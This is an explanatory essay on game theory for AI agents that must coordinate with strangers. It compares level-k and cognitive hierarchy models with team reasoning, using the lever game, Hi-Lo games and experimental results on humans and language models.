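# Team reasoning or level-k: which model of human coordination should an AI agent assume with unfamiliar people?

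## Coordinating with a stranger without an agreed convention

In a coordination game, the players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices fits. For example, two drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road will pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and will otherwise collide. People solve most such games by talking or out of habit. Coordination is harder when strangers meet only once, cannot talk and have agreed on nothing, but people often manage it even then. An artificial agent (a program that chooses its own actions) faces the same problem whenever it has to coordinate with an unfamiliar person. It then needs a partner model, which is an assumption about how that person will choose.

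### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they match on any of nine levers, 0.9 if they match on the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

The standard way to train agents for a cooperative task is self-play, in which one learning process controls both players and adjusts them until their joint score stops rising. In the lever game, both players start by pulling levers more or less at random. By chance, they pull one of the nine 1-point levers slightly more often than the others, so they match on it more often. Each player then gains by pulling it more, which makes it a still better choice for the other. Training ends with both players choosing that lever and earning a perfect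 score of 1.0. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is the only one this kind of training never selects.

Suppose a second developer trains an agent in the same way, and the two agents meet. The second agent has also settled on a 1-point lever, but nothing in either training run made the two agents choose the same one. They match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both had pulled the slightly worse lever, they would have scored 0.9, about eight times as much. Researchers call pairing agents from separate training runs cross-play, and pairing an agent with its own training partner self-play.

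The same thing happens in larger tasks. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid each other. Each training run produces robots that all swerve left or all swerve right, so a robot from one run crashes into a robot from another about half the time. Hu and colleagues measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents from one of the strongest methods of the day averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner from their own training and 2.52 with partners from other runs, some of which used a slightly different network.

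### Kinds of coordination game

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most on average, given what that player expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is best-responding to the others. The lever game has an equilibrium for each lever, including the 0.9 lever, because a player who is certain that their partner will pull a particular lever should pull the same one. Working out the equilibria therefore does not tell a player which lever to pull. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes coordination with strangers as a problem of equilibrium selection, in which partners who have never communicated must choose the same one of several good equilibria.

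How hard it is to coordinate depends on the payoffs. In a pure coordination game, every match pays both players the same amount, as when two people win a prize for both writing "heads" or both writing "tails". In a Hi-Lo game, the players' interests don't conflict, but some matches pay both of them more than others. For example, matching on A might pay 10 each and matching on B 1 each. In an unequal-payoff coordination game, the players prefer different matches. For example, A might pay one player 6 and the other 5, and B the reverse. The lever game is a Hi-Lo game, but nine options tie for the highest payoff, so a player who aims for the highest payoff still has to guess which of the nine the other will choose.

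### Labels, conventions and focal points

Those nine levers are symmetric options, meaning that swapping any two would leave the game unchanged, so nobody could tell them apart without labels. A label is a name, picture or position that distinguishes an option without affecting its payoff. Without labels, players can single out only the 0.9 lever, but labels also let them single out the leftmost or rightmost lever in a row, or a red one if one is painted red.

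The economist Thomas Schelling showed in the 1950s that people can use the labels of their options to coordinate. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, trying to match someone else given the same instruction, and 36 chose heads. Two people picked at random from that group would match about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they each flipped a coin. His best-known question was where to meet a stranger in New York City with no chance to arrange it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students would have waited under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

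Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out to all the players and that each of them uses to match the others. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he wrote that a focal point serves "each person's expectations of what the other expects him to be expected to do" (quoted in Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024, *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*). A bench I love in Central Park won't help me find you unless you would also think of it and expect me to.

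Schelling got the idea on a road trip. In Steelman's 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*, he recalled losing one of his two travelling companions in San Antonio when a police officer made him move the car. Afterwards the three spent an afternoon thinking, separately and in silence, about where they would meet if it happened again in another city. The place had to exist in every city, be the only one of its kind there, be easy for any police officer to give directions to, and be reachable by public transport. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three men chose the post office, because they had been collecting their mail at post offices along the way. They had looked for a rule that would work if all of them followed it, but they had also relied on shared experience that no outsider would have had.

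Shared experience often takes the form of a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats a social convention as a regularity that a group widely observes even though some alternative would have been as good. For example, everyone in the United States drives on the right, but driving on the left would have worked as well. A convention needs no explicit agreement. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without discussing it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in 1969, describing conventions as behavioural regularities that solve coordination problems in a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view.

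A convention already exists when the players meet, whereas a focal point can work the first time anyone faces the problem. But the boundary between them is blurry. Schelling told Steelman that students had answered Grand Central because most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, dating couples met in New York, and all the trains went to that station. Later students he asked almost never gave that answer.

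People sometimes agree on conventions in advance, as when Hanabi players adopt a published system for reading hints or strangers in a pickup soccer game decide who goes in goal. Chirra and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from coordinating without any agreement. But people bring habits even when they have agreed on nothing. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports a measure of how far play in a hint-based card game depends on conventions. The figure was about 26 percentage points for people and between about 2 and 22 for the trained agents in the comparison. An agent that meets a person is likely to encounter conventions it does not know.

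### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating at the first meeting with a partner from outside the agent's own training. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several developers should all adopt if their agents must work together on tasks nobody can foresee and the developers cannot share information about the finished agents. Neither agent sees any data on the other's behaviour. In the strict version, which Treutlein and colleagues formalised as label-free coordination, the players share the structure of the task but no labels for its options. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, picks the 0.9 lever under those conditions.

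Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it as building an agent that can cooperate on the fly with teammates without prior coordination. The agent can't control its teammates, who share its main objective but may have others of their own, but it can usually watch them. A common design gives the agent a set of possible types of teammate, each with its own way of choosing, and a starting probability for each type. During play, the agent raises the probability of the types that would have acted as the teammate did, and plans accordingly. If the game is a single pull of a lever, the agent has no earlier play to watch and can act only on its starting probabilities, which are a partner model.

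Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues instead define a zero-shot agent as one that needs to do well only with partners also built for zero-shot coordination, whereas an ad hoc agent has to cope with any partner. Treutlein and colleagues note that in the lever game, an ad hoc agent trained against a population of self-play agents would spread its choices over the 1-point levers, because its partners choose among those, while a zero-shot agent would always pull the 0.9-point lever. Each strategy suits the partners it was designed for, but a person who walks up to the levers was neither built for zero-shot coordination nor trained by self-play.

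Coordinating with strangers has recently become much easier for artificial agents, at least in some well-known test games. Chirra and colleagues had language models write and refine programs that play Overcooked V2, a cooperative kitchen game. On one layout, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with partners from the same run and 196 with programs from separate runs. Ordinary self-play agents had averaged 172 and 36. Chirra and colleagues consider such agreement between runs necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with outsiders, including people.

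Language models can still fail to coordinate in simpler games. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested several models, mostly from late 2025, on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal for free with a light bulb, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. Without an agreed code, the bulb is worth nothing on average, while removing the wall secures 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2, as the second player, took it to mean the dog and called that the natural convention. In another game, one lever had the higher payoff, 1.01, and a different one was marked with a big red arrow. Either would have worked if both players had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably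 chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

### Describing people and responding to them

Hu and colleagues grant that if we could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response. But we don't yet have accurate predictions for complex cooperative tasks. Until we do, an agent needs an assumption that leads to good choices, even if another theory describes people better.

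The lever game shows that an agent with an accurate description of people can score less than one with a false belief about them. Suppose 15% of people pull the 0.9 lever and the other 85% are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers. "People go for a 1-point lever" is then a good description, but an agent that follows it and pulls one of those levers scores about 0.09 on average. An agent that wrongly believes everyone pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.135, and it would do better than the first agent as long as more than about 11% of people pulled that lever. If most people pulled the leftmost lever instead, both agents would do badly compared with one that had noticed. In other games the choice of theory makes no difference. If matching on A earns each player 10 and matching on B earns each 1, an agent would choose A under nearly any sensible theory of people, so it loses nothing by holding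 a false one.

An agent can approach coordination with a stranger in three ways. Level-k theory assumes that a level-0 player chooses non-strategically, either at random or by immediate appeal, and that a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. If people reason this way, the agent should predict the stranger's choice and make the matching one. According to the theory of team reasoning, people work out which combination of choices is best for the group and then play their own part in it, so the agent should do the same. The agent could also adopt neither theory, collect data on what people have chosen, and learn to respond to that.

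A level-k player whose level 0 chooses at random picks a 1-point lever, while a team reasoner who cannot tell those nine levers apart picks the 0.9-point lever. Experiments on people have not clearly favored either theory. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning. The other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, a variant of level-k in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

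The three answers should be compared in situations the agent's designers did not study, because the agent will have to use its partner model there too. One such situation is a new task for which nobody has collected data on people's choices, so the agent has to judge for itself which option will seem obvious. Another is a change in the payoffs. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often help people coordinate when the payoffs are equal, but are much less effective when the payoffs are even slightly unequal. The third is a partner of unknown background. Some of the programs in the study by Hayler and colleagues relied on alphabetical order, which puts the cat before the dog in English but after it in German, where *Hund* precedes *Katze*.

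## The case for assuming level-k reasoning

Economists developed level-k theory to explain games in which people stop thinking well before they reach the equilibrium. In the best-known example, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so it makes no sense to name a higher number. If nobody does, it makes no sense to go above 45, and repeating the argument leaves only zero, the equilibrium. But Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

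A shorter chain of reasoning gives numbers in roughly this range. Someone who thinks the others will name numbers at random expects an average of 50, and so names 33. Someone who thinks the others will name 33 will name 22. Rosemarie Nagel explained the game this way in 1995, a year after Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published a similar model of other games. Economists still build on her model. For example, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) extends it to games that the same people play repeatedly.

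### Levels and beliefs

A level-0 player forms no belief about the other player, and a player at each higher level believes the other is exactly one level below. To put this formally, let u(a, b) be a player's payoff from choosing a when the partner chooses b, and let pₖ(b) be the probability that a level-k partner chooses b. A level-k player picks the option a with the highest value of

Σ pₖ₋₁(b) × u(a, b), summed over every option b,

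and picks at random if several options tie. The theorist has to supply p₀, and the choices at all higher levels follow from it.

Players above level 0 are therefore rational in the sense that they do the best they can given their beliefs. Their only mistake is that their beliefs about other people are too simple. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the experiments and concludes that most people reason one to three steps beyond level 0.

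It would be odd for a level-5 player to think that everyone else is at exactly level 4. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which Camerer and his co-authors proposed, players know how common each lower level is but assume that nobody else reasons as far as they do. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, a level-k player believes the share is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

for each level h below k, and zero for level k and above. Camerer and colleagues defend this by pointing to evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

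They also assume the levels follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!, whose only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. They found that values of τ between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games, and suggested 1.5 as a general guess. With τ at 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% at higher levels. A level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and in a large group would name about 27 in the number game instead of 22.

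### Two versions of level 0

In most applications, level 0 chooses each option with equal probability. Camerer and colleagues called this a "placeholder assumption". It lets a theorist apply the theory to any game without knowing how people see the options. But when the options have labels, people rarely choose at random. In the other version of the theory, level 0 chooses whatever has the most immediate appeal.

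An option has primary salience for you if you would pick it when nothing depends on your choice. It has secondary salience if you think other people would pick it. Bardsley and colleagues illustrate the difference with birth years. If someone asks you to name any year, you might name your birth year. If you have to guess which year someone else named, you should think of their birth year. In the immediate-appeal version, level 0 acts on primary salience and level 1 on secondary salience. If a grandmother and her grandson were both at level 1 and tried to name the same year, they would fail because each would name the other's birth year.

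Payoffs can have immediate appeal too. In their 2008 study of unequal payoffs, Crawford and colleagues assumed that a level-0 player chooses the highest payoff to themselves and uses the labels only to break ties. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) point out in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* that this player behaves just like a level-1 player who expects the partner to choose at random. If no label stands out, this version of level-k therefore differs from one with a random level-0 player only in how the levels are numbered and in whether anyone actually chooses at random.

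### The lever game

Suppose a level-0 player pulls each of the ten levers with probability 1/10. A level-1 player then expects to earn 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 from any 1-point lever and 1/10 × 0.9 = 0.09 from the 0.9-point lever, so they pull one of the nine 1-point levers at random. A level-2 player expects their partner to pull each 1-point lever with probability 1/9 and never to pull the 0.9-point lever, so they expect to earn about 0.11 from a 1-point lever and nothing from the 0.9-point lever. The same calculation applies at every higher level.

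Cognitive hierarchy theory leads to the same choice. In this theory, a player at level 2 or above allows for some partners who pull levers at random, but each 1-point lever is still more likely to match the partner's choice and is worth more points.

Two players at level 1 or above therefore match one time in nine, as often as two self-play agents from separate training runs. Neither player considers what would happen if both reasoned the same way. Faillo and colleagues describe a smaller game with the same feature, in which matching on either of two options pays 10 and matching on the third pays 9. A level-1 player expects 3.33 from either of the first two options and 3 from the third, so avoids the third.

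Since everyone from level 1 up behaves alike, we can't learn a person's level by watching them play the lever game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that many standard games have this problem. It doesn't matter within the lever game, because an agent would respond to all of these levels in the same way, but it matters if the agent wants to use what it has seen to predict the person's choices in another game.

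### When each player prefers a different match

Now suppose that Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5 if both choose A, Ann gets 5 and Bob gets 6 if both choose B, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. A level-0 player again chooses at random.

At level 1, Ann expects 3 from A and 2.5 from B, so she chooses A. Bob's payoffs are reversed, so he chooses B, and they fail to coordinate. At level 2, Ann expects Bob to choose B, so she chooses B too. Bob expects Ann to choose A, so he chooses A, and they fail again. At level 3, each expects the other to give way, so both go back to their own favorite. The choices keep alternating like this at higher levels, so two players at the same level above 0 always fail to coordinate.

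Two level-k players coordinate if one is at an odd level and the other is at an even level above 0. For example, if Ann is at level 1 and Bob is at level 2, Ann chooses her favorite, A, and Bob expects this and chooses A too. If a share q of people choose their own favorite, two strangers match with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. In the cognitive hierarchy version with τ at 1.5, a level-3 player gives way instead of insisting, because level-1 partners outnumber level-2 ones. About 51% of people choose their own favorite overall, so strangers match about half the time.

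Differences in depth of reasoning can therefore help people when someone needs to give way. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri use a similar analysis to explain experiments in which people decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Participants coordinated better than they would have in the equilibrium where everyone randomises in the same way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called an earlier result of this kind "magic".

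Level-k theory predicts that unequal payoffs will undo the effect of a salient label. When the payoffs are equal, level-0 players choose the labeled option, so players at every higher level do too, and everybody matches. But if each player earns even slightly more from a different option, level-0 players in Crawford and colleagues' 2008 model choose the option that pays them more, and higher-level players have no reason to consider the label either. The results of their experiments broadly matched this prediction.

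### Giving an agent a forecast

The strongest reason to build level-k reasoning into an agent is that it gives a definite forecast. Equilibrium analysis of the lever game doesn't determine which lever people will pull, but a cognitive hierarchy with a given τ assigns a probability to each one. With τ at 1.5, the predicted chance that a stranger pulls the 0.9-point lever is about 2%, and the chance for each 1-point lever is about 11%. The agent can respond to what the whole mixture of people is likely to do without having a level of its own. Developers can also train the hierarchy directly through k-level training, in which each agent learns to play with the one a level below it.

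The agent can also use the forecast to tell when coordination is likely to fail. Suppose it could take a certain 0.2 points instead of pulling a lever. If it expects to match one time in nine, it should take the 0.2. An agent that trusted the stranger to find the 0.9-point lever would turn down the offer, and if the level-k forecast were right it would earn only about 0.02 on average. In the game with A and B, an agent that expects to miss half the time should give up a point or two for a chance to talk first. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri argue more generally that level-k models predict when people will depart from equilibrium, in what way and how often.

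Once we have estimated τ, we can mechanically calculate forecasts for games that nobody has played. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a cognitive hierarchy as a benchmark in 1,500 variants of a game in which players request sums of money and earn a bonus for asking for slightly less than their opponent. We should estimate τ from people, because language models are a poor substitute for them here. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a language model plays at a single level, whereas a human population is a mixture of levels. Making the model's output more random spreads its choices more widely around that level but doesn't reproduce the mixture.

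### How well the models predict people

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared the main models of human play on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, taken from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different divisions of the games. They scored each model by how much more probable the observed choices were under it than under random choice.

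The choices were about 10⁹⁰ times as probable under the Poisson cognitive hierarchy as under random choice, and plain level-k did about as well. The ratios are this large because even a small advantage on each choice multiplies over many choices. On all but two of the individual datasets, an equilibrium model with random error added did worse than every behavioral model tested.

Stahl and Wilson's 1994 version of level-k scored best among the established models, at about 10¹⁰⁹. Its players choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so they make mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Wright and Leyton-Brown then combined this kind of error with a Poisson cognitive hierarchy. The resulting model had two parameters instead of five and scored about 10¹¹⁰.

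Allowing for small mistakes matters in the lever game, because a level-1 player loses only 0.01 points on average by pulling the 0.9-point lever. With Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimates and each point worth a dollar, Stahl and Wilson's model predicts that people pull that lever about 8% of the time. A 1-point lever is still the better choice for the agent, but only narrowly, since the 0.9-point lever becomes better once about 11% of people pull it.

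The estimates also include many more level-0 players than theorists usually assume. In Stahl and Wilson's model, the median estimates were 32% at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. For the cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommended. A τ between 0.70 and 0.76 would put nearly half the population at level 0.

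If so many people are at level 0, it matters what they do. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced random choice with a weighted mixture of simple rules. They tried every combination of six rules, and the best one used four of them:

- choose the option with the highest possible payoff
- choose the option with the best worst case
- choose an option that could lead to the most equal payoffs
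- choose the option that would pay most if both players chose the same one (in games where the players' roles are interchangeable)

Replacing random level-0 choice with rules improved the predictions of all three level-based models tested, especially plain level-k and the plain cognitive hierarchy. The estimated share of level-0 players rose from 32% with random choice to 37% with the rules, and to 58% when the rules also considered the size of the payoffs. These estimates suggest that a large part of the population really does play at level 0, although many economists treat level 0 as existing only in the minds of higher-level players.

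The richer level 0 makes the 0.9-point lever look even less promising. The rules about the highest payoff and about both players choosing the same option favor the nine 1-point levers, and the other two rules don't distinguish among the ten levers.

These results are good evidence for level-k over equilibrium but weaker evidence for it over team reasoning, which the comparison did not include. Wright and Leyton-Brown also left out any rule that depended on how the options were presented, so an agent can't use their models to predict whether people will prefer the leftmost lever or the red one.

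### Can level 0 explain anything?

Critics object that a theorist can explain almost any behavior by choosing a suitable level 0. In the lever game, for example, suppose that 15% of level-0 players pull the 0.9-point lever because it is the odd one out, and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine. A level-1 player then earns more on average from the 0.9-point lever and pulls it, as does everyone at higher levels. The new assumption about level-0 players reverses the theory's prediction, even though many of the theory's users believe that no real people are level 0. Faillo and colleagues warn that if theorists can call any unconventional reasoning "naive", they could put team reasoning into level 0, which would make level-k theory trivial.

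The same problem can arise by accident. GameNet, a neural network that was for several years the best predictor of human choices in games of this kind, had one part for level 0 and another for the higher levels. It worked best without the higher levels, which seemed to count against level-k reasoning. But d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the level-0 part was flexible enough to imitate a player who predicts the opponent and responds. They replaced that part with one that provably can't do this. With higher levels added, the new model predicted about as well as GameNet, but without them it fitted the data very poorly. They still estimated that more than 75% of the population was at level 0.

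Defenders of the theory reply that we can measure level 0 separately. Experimenters can ask one group of people to pick an option, with nothing at stake, and another group to guess what the first group picked. The picks measure primary salience and the guesses measure secondary salience. The theory then has to predict how a third group will coordinate, without adjusting level 0 to fit. Bardsley and colleagues tested the theory with such picking and guessing tasks.

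Wright and Leyton-Brown describe another way to measure level 0. In an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski, teams of two played the number game, and each player sent their teammate a single message arguing for a choice. The messages showed where people's reasoning started. These starting points were not uniformly random, and higher-level players' beliefs about level 0 were very close to what level-0 players actually proposed. This supports the idea that people can anticipate naive choices. But another experiment measured level 0 by people's hurried first answers in the same game and found no significant difference from random choice.

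Measuring level 0 can also count against the theory. Crawford and Iriberri had used a salience-based level 0 to explain how people play hide-and-seek, where the seeker wants to choose the same location as the hider and the hider wants to avoid this, but they estimated each location's salience from the hide-and-seek choices themselves. Wolff (2017) measured salience in four separate experiments and found that the model didn't explain those choices with any of the four measures. A modified version fitted hide-and-seek well, but neither version could account for a game in which both players wanted to choose different locations from each other. None of these are coordination games, so the failure doesn't show that measured salience would mislead an agent trying to match someone. But it does mean that an agent shouldn't rely on a level 0 inferred from the same choices it was supposed to explain.

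Theorists can also limit what counts as level 0. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018), Wright and Leyton-Brown propose that a nonstrategic player reduces each outcome to a single number, such as their own payoff or the sum of both payoffs, and chooses using only those numbers. The player can't recover the partner's separate payoffs, so they can't work out what the partner would want to do and respond to it, which keeps higher-level reasoning out of level 0. But the definition also includes a player who adds up both payoffs, looks for the best total the pair can reliably reach, and plays their own part in it. In the lever game, that player would pull the 0.9-point lever, and a level-1 player who expected this would pull it too.

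## The case for assuming team reasoning

In the 1990s, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, in which each player does their part in whatever is best for the group. Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold edited Bacharach's unfinished book on the theory, *Beyond Individual Choice*, which was published in 2006 after his death. All three argue that standard game theory can't justify one of the easiest choices people make.

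### An obvious choice that is hard to justify

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, give the example of doubles partners in tennis. The server can aim wide or down the center line, and the server's partner has to prepare for a return from one or the other. They have no chance of winning the point if they choose differently, and they are twice as likely to win it if both choose wide as if both choose center. This is a Hi-Lo game with two options, high and low. Each player gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently.

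If the server thinks the partner will choose high with probability p, high earns 2p on average and low earns 1 − p, so high is better if p is above 1/3. But the server has no way to work out p. The partner wants to match the server, so their choice depends on what they expect the server to do, which depends on what they think the server expects of them, and so on. Two perfectly rational players can reason like this forever without finding a reason to choose high. If each expected the other to choose low, both would be right to choose low.

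Colman and colleagues argue that a server who knows nothing about the partner contradicts themselves if they choose high because they put the probability that the partner chooses high at 1/2. If this reasoning were valid, the partner could use it too and would certainly choose high, so the probability would be 1. A level-1 player avoids the contradiction by believing that the partner chooses at random. Level-k theory therefore predicts the right choice, and more than 96% of people do choose high in experiments. But Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, find it unsatisfactory to have to assume imperfect rationality to explain what people do in such a simple game.

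Assuming that the players care about each other doesn't help. If each wanted to maximise the sum of both payoffs, high would be worth 4 and low 2, and they would face the same problem with larger numbers. Disliking inequality makes no difference either, because the players always receive equal amounts.

### Asking what "we" should do

The players get stuck because each asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on the other player. According to Gold and Sugden, they can instead ask "What should we do?" The answer is that both should choose high, and each can then do their own part without first predicting the other's choice. Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument with four premises:

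1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group.
3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of choices gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

The last three premises must be common knowledge, meaning that all members know them, know that the others know them, and so on. The conclusion is that I should play my part in the best combination.

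To identify with a group is to think of it as a single agent pursuing a single goal. Bacharach believed that the thought of "we" either comes to mind or doesn't, without people deciding, much as they see either a duck or a rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. He suggested that it comes to mind more easily when the players could get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than some other outcome, as the tennis partners would if both chose center. Sugden thinks people have more of a choice about whether to reason as a team.

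Gold points out in *Team Reasoning* that neither of them thinks a person can work out from their goals that they ought to team reason, because goals always belong to some agent, and the person would first have to settle whether that agent was "I" or "we". The theory therefore shows that people who identify with a group can rationally choose high, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular stranger will identify with the pair.

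### The group's payoff

A team reasoner needs a way to rank outcomes for the group. Bacharach used a group utility function U(u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs. He required it to rise when one player gains and the other doesn't lose. Faillo and colleagues also treat it as symmetric, so that U(6, 5) = U(5, 6), because anonymous players have no reason to favor either player. In the game where Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B, matching on A is therefore as good for the group as matching on B, and the players need something else, such as a label, to choose between them.

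Many writers take U to be the average of the two payoffs, which means the group might sacrifice one member for the benefit of the rest. Sugden rejects this and treats team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, in which each player must end up with more than they could have guaranteed themselves alone. In a Hi-Lo game the players' payoffs are equal, so these versions rank the outcomes the same way.

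### When the partner may not think as a team

Bacharach also wanted to explain how someone should team reason if the other player might not. Gold and Sugden illustrate his answer with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the group's payoff, U, is the average of the two players' payoffs, it is 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one defects.

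Suppose each player independently thinks in terms of "we" with probability ω, and otherwise defects. If those who think in terms of "we" plan to cooperate, the group's expected payoff is

ω² × 8 + 2ω(1 − ω) × 5 + (1 − ω)² × 6.

The three terms cover the cases in which both players follow the plan, only one does, and neither does. If they plan to defect, the group gets 6 for certain. Cooperating is the better plan if ω is above 1/2. It gives the group 6.96 on average when ω is 0.8, but 5.76 when ω is 0.3. Bacharach called this way of choosing a plan circumspect team reasoning.

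The same calculation works for the lever game. Suppose that players who don't think in terms of "we" pull a 1-point lever at random, as a level-1 player would. If the team reasoners plan to pull the 0.9-point lever, the pair can expect ω² × 0.9 + (1 − ω)² × 1/9. If they also plan to pull a 1-point lever at random, the pair can expect 1/9. The 0.9-point lever is the better plan if ω is above about 22%. This is higher than the 11% threshold for a single agent, because the pair also misses out on points when only the partner follows the plan.

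Bacharach supposed that people who come to see a problem as "ours" also sense how likely others are to do the same. But he left ω unexplained. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, tries to explain it with a model in which people switch back and forth between "I" and "we" while thinking about a problem. Without an accepted theory of ω, an agent's developers would have to estimate it from how people behave.

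In Sugden's version of team reasoning, people do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others endorse the same reasoning and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty, where each country commits itself in advance but is bound only once enough countries have signed.

Bacharach's and Sugden's versions of team reasoning can lead to different choices. Suppose a group does better if one person cooperates than if nobody does. Someone who follows Bacharach's version will cooperate even when almost certain that the other player will take advantage of them, because cooperating is still best for the group. Someone who follows Sugden's version won't, because they lack assurance that the other player will do their part.

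Strangers can get this assurance from experience. For example, if passersby in a town generally give directions when asked, people who live there have some evidence that others in the town will do their part. But someone who has never dealt with an artificial agent lacks such evidence about agents, and may not expect one to think in terms of "we".

### Choosing between rules

In the lever game, the players can't tell the nine 1-point levers apart, so team reasoners who ask "What should we do?" can't agree on a particular one. They have to choose between rules that each of them can find and follow separately, such as "pull one of the 1-point levers" or "pull the 0.9-point lever". Bacharach developed a similar idea in his 1993 variable frame theory, in which people can intentionally choose an option only if they can think of it in a way that sets it apart.

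Suppose both players follow the rule "pick one of these" for n options that they can't tell apart, each paying x for a match. Whichever option the first player picks, the second picks the same one with probability 1/n, so the rule is worth x/n on average.

In a game of Schelling's, players get 10 for matching on any of three options and 9 for matching on the fourth. The expected payoff is 10/3, or about 3.33, if both players follow the rule "pick one of the 10s", and 9 if both follow "pick the 9". In the lever game, the corresponding values are 1/9 and 0.9. When players compare rules rather than individual options, each game becomes a Hi-Lo game in which the lower-paying option is the "high" choice. Team reasoners choose that option because it is the only one of its kind.

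The 0.9-point lever would remain the team's best choice even if its payoff fell to 0.12, but a level-1 player who expects random choices would pull it only if it paid at least as much as the others. In general, if n indistinguishable options each pay x, the two theories disagree when the unique option pays between x/n and x. This range widens as n grows. When n is 1, as in the tennis example, the theories always agree.

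Labels change the calculation by dividing the options into smaller classes. If one of the 1-point levers is red, "pull the red lever" is worth 1, more than the 0.9-point lever. But this works only if the partner also notices the color and thinks of using it. If one person in five would overlook it, a player who pulls the red lever can expect at most 0.8 and should prefer the 0.9-point lever.

An agent therefore has to group the options as the person would. A program that stores the levers in a numbered list can tell all ten apart, but this doesn't help if the person sees nine of them as identical. Team reasoning doesn't explain which differences people will notice, so an agent needs another source for that knowledge.

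### Taking part in the reasoning

The best argument for building team reasoning into an agent is that the agent can take part in the reasoning as well as predict it. An agent that relies on level-k theory must estimate how level-0 players choose and how many people are at each level. In the simple version of team reasoning, the agent needs to know only the payoffs and which options the person can tell apart. It then does the same calculation as the person and reaches the same answer. Two agents from different developers could also coordinate this way.

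The reasoning also works when both players know about it. If a person learns that the agent always pulls the 0.9-point lever, they have an even better reason to pull it themselves. But players in level-k theory always believe their partner thinks less deeply than they do, so two of them can't both be right. Colman and colleagues compare this to Lake Wobegon, the fictional town where all the children are above average.

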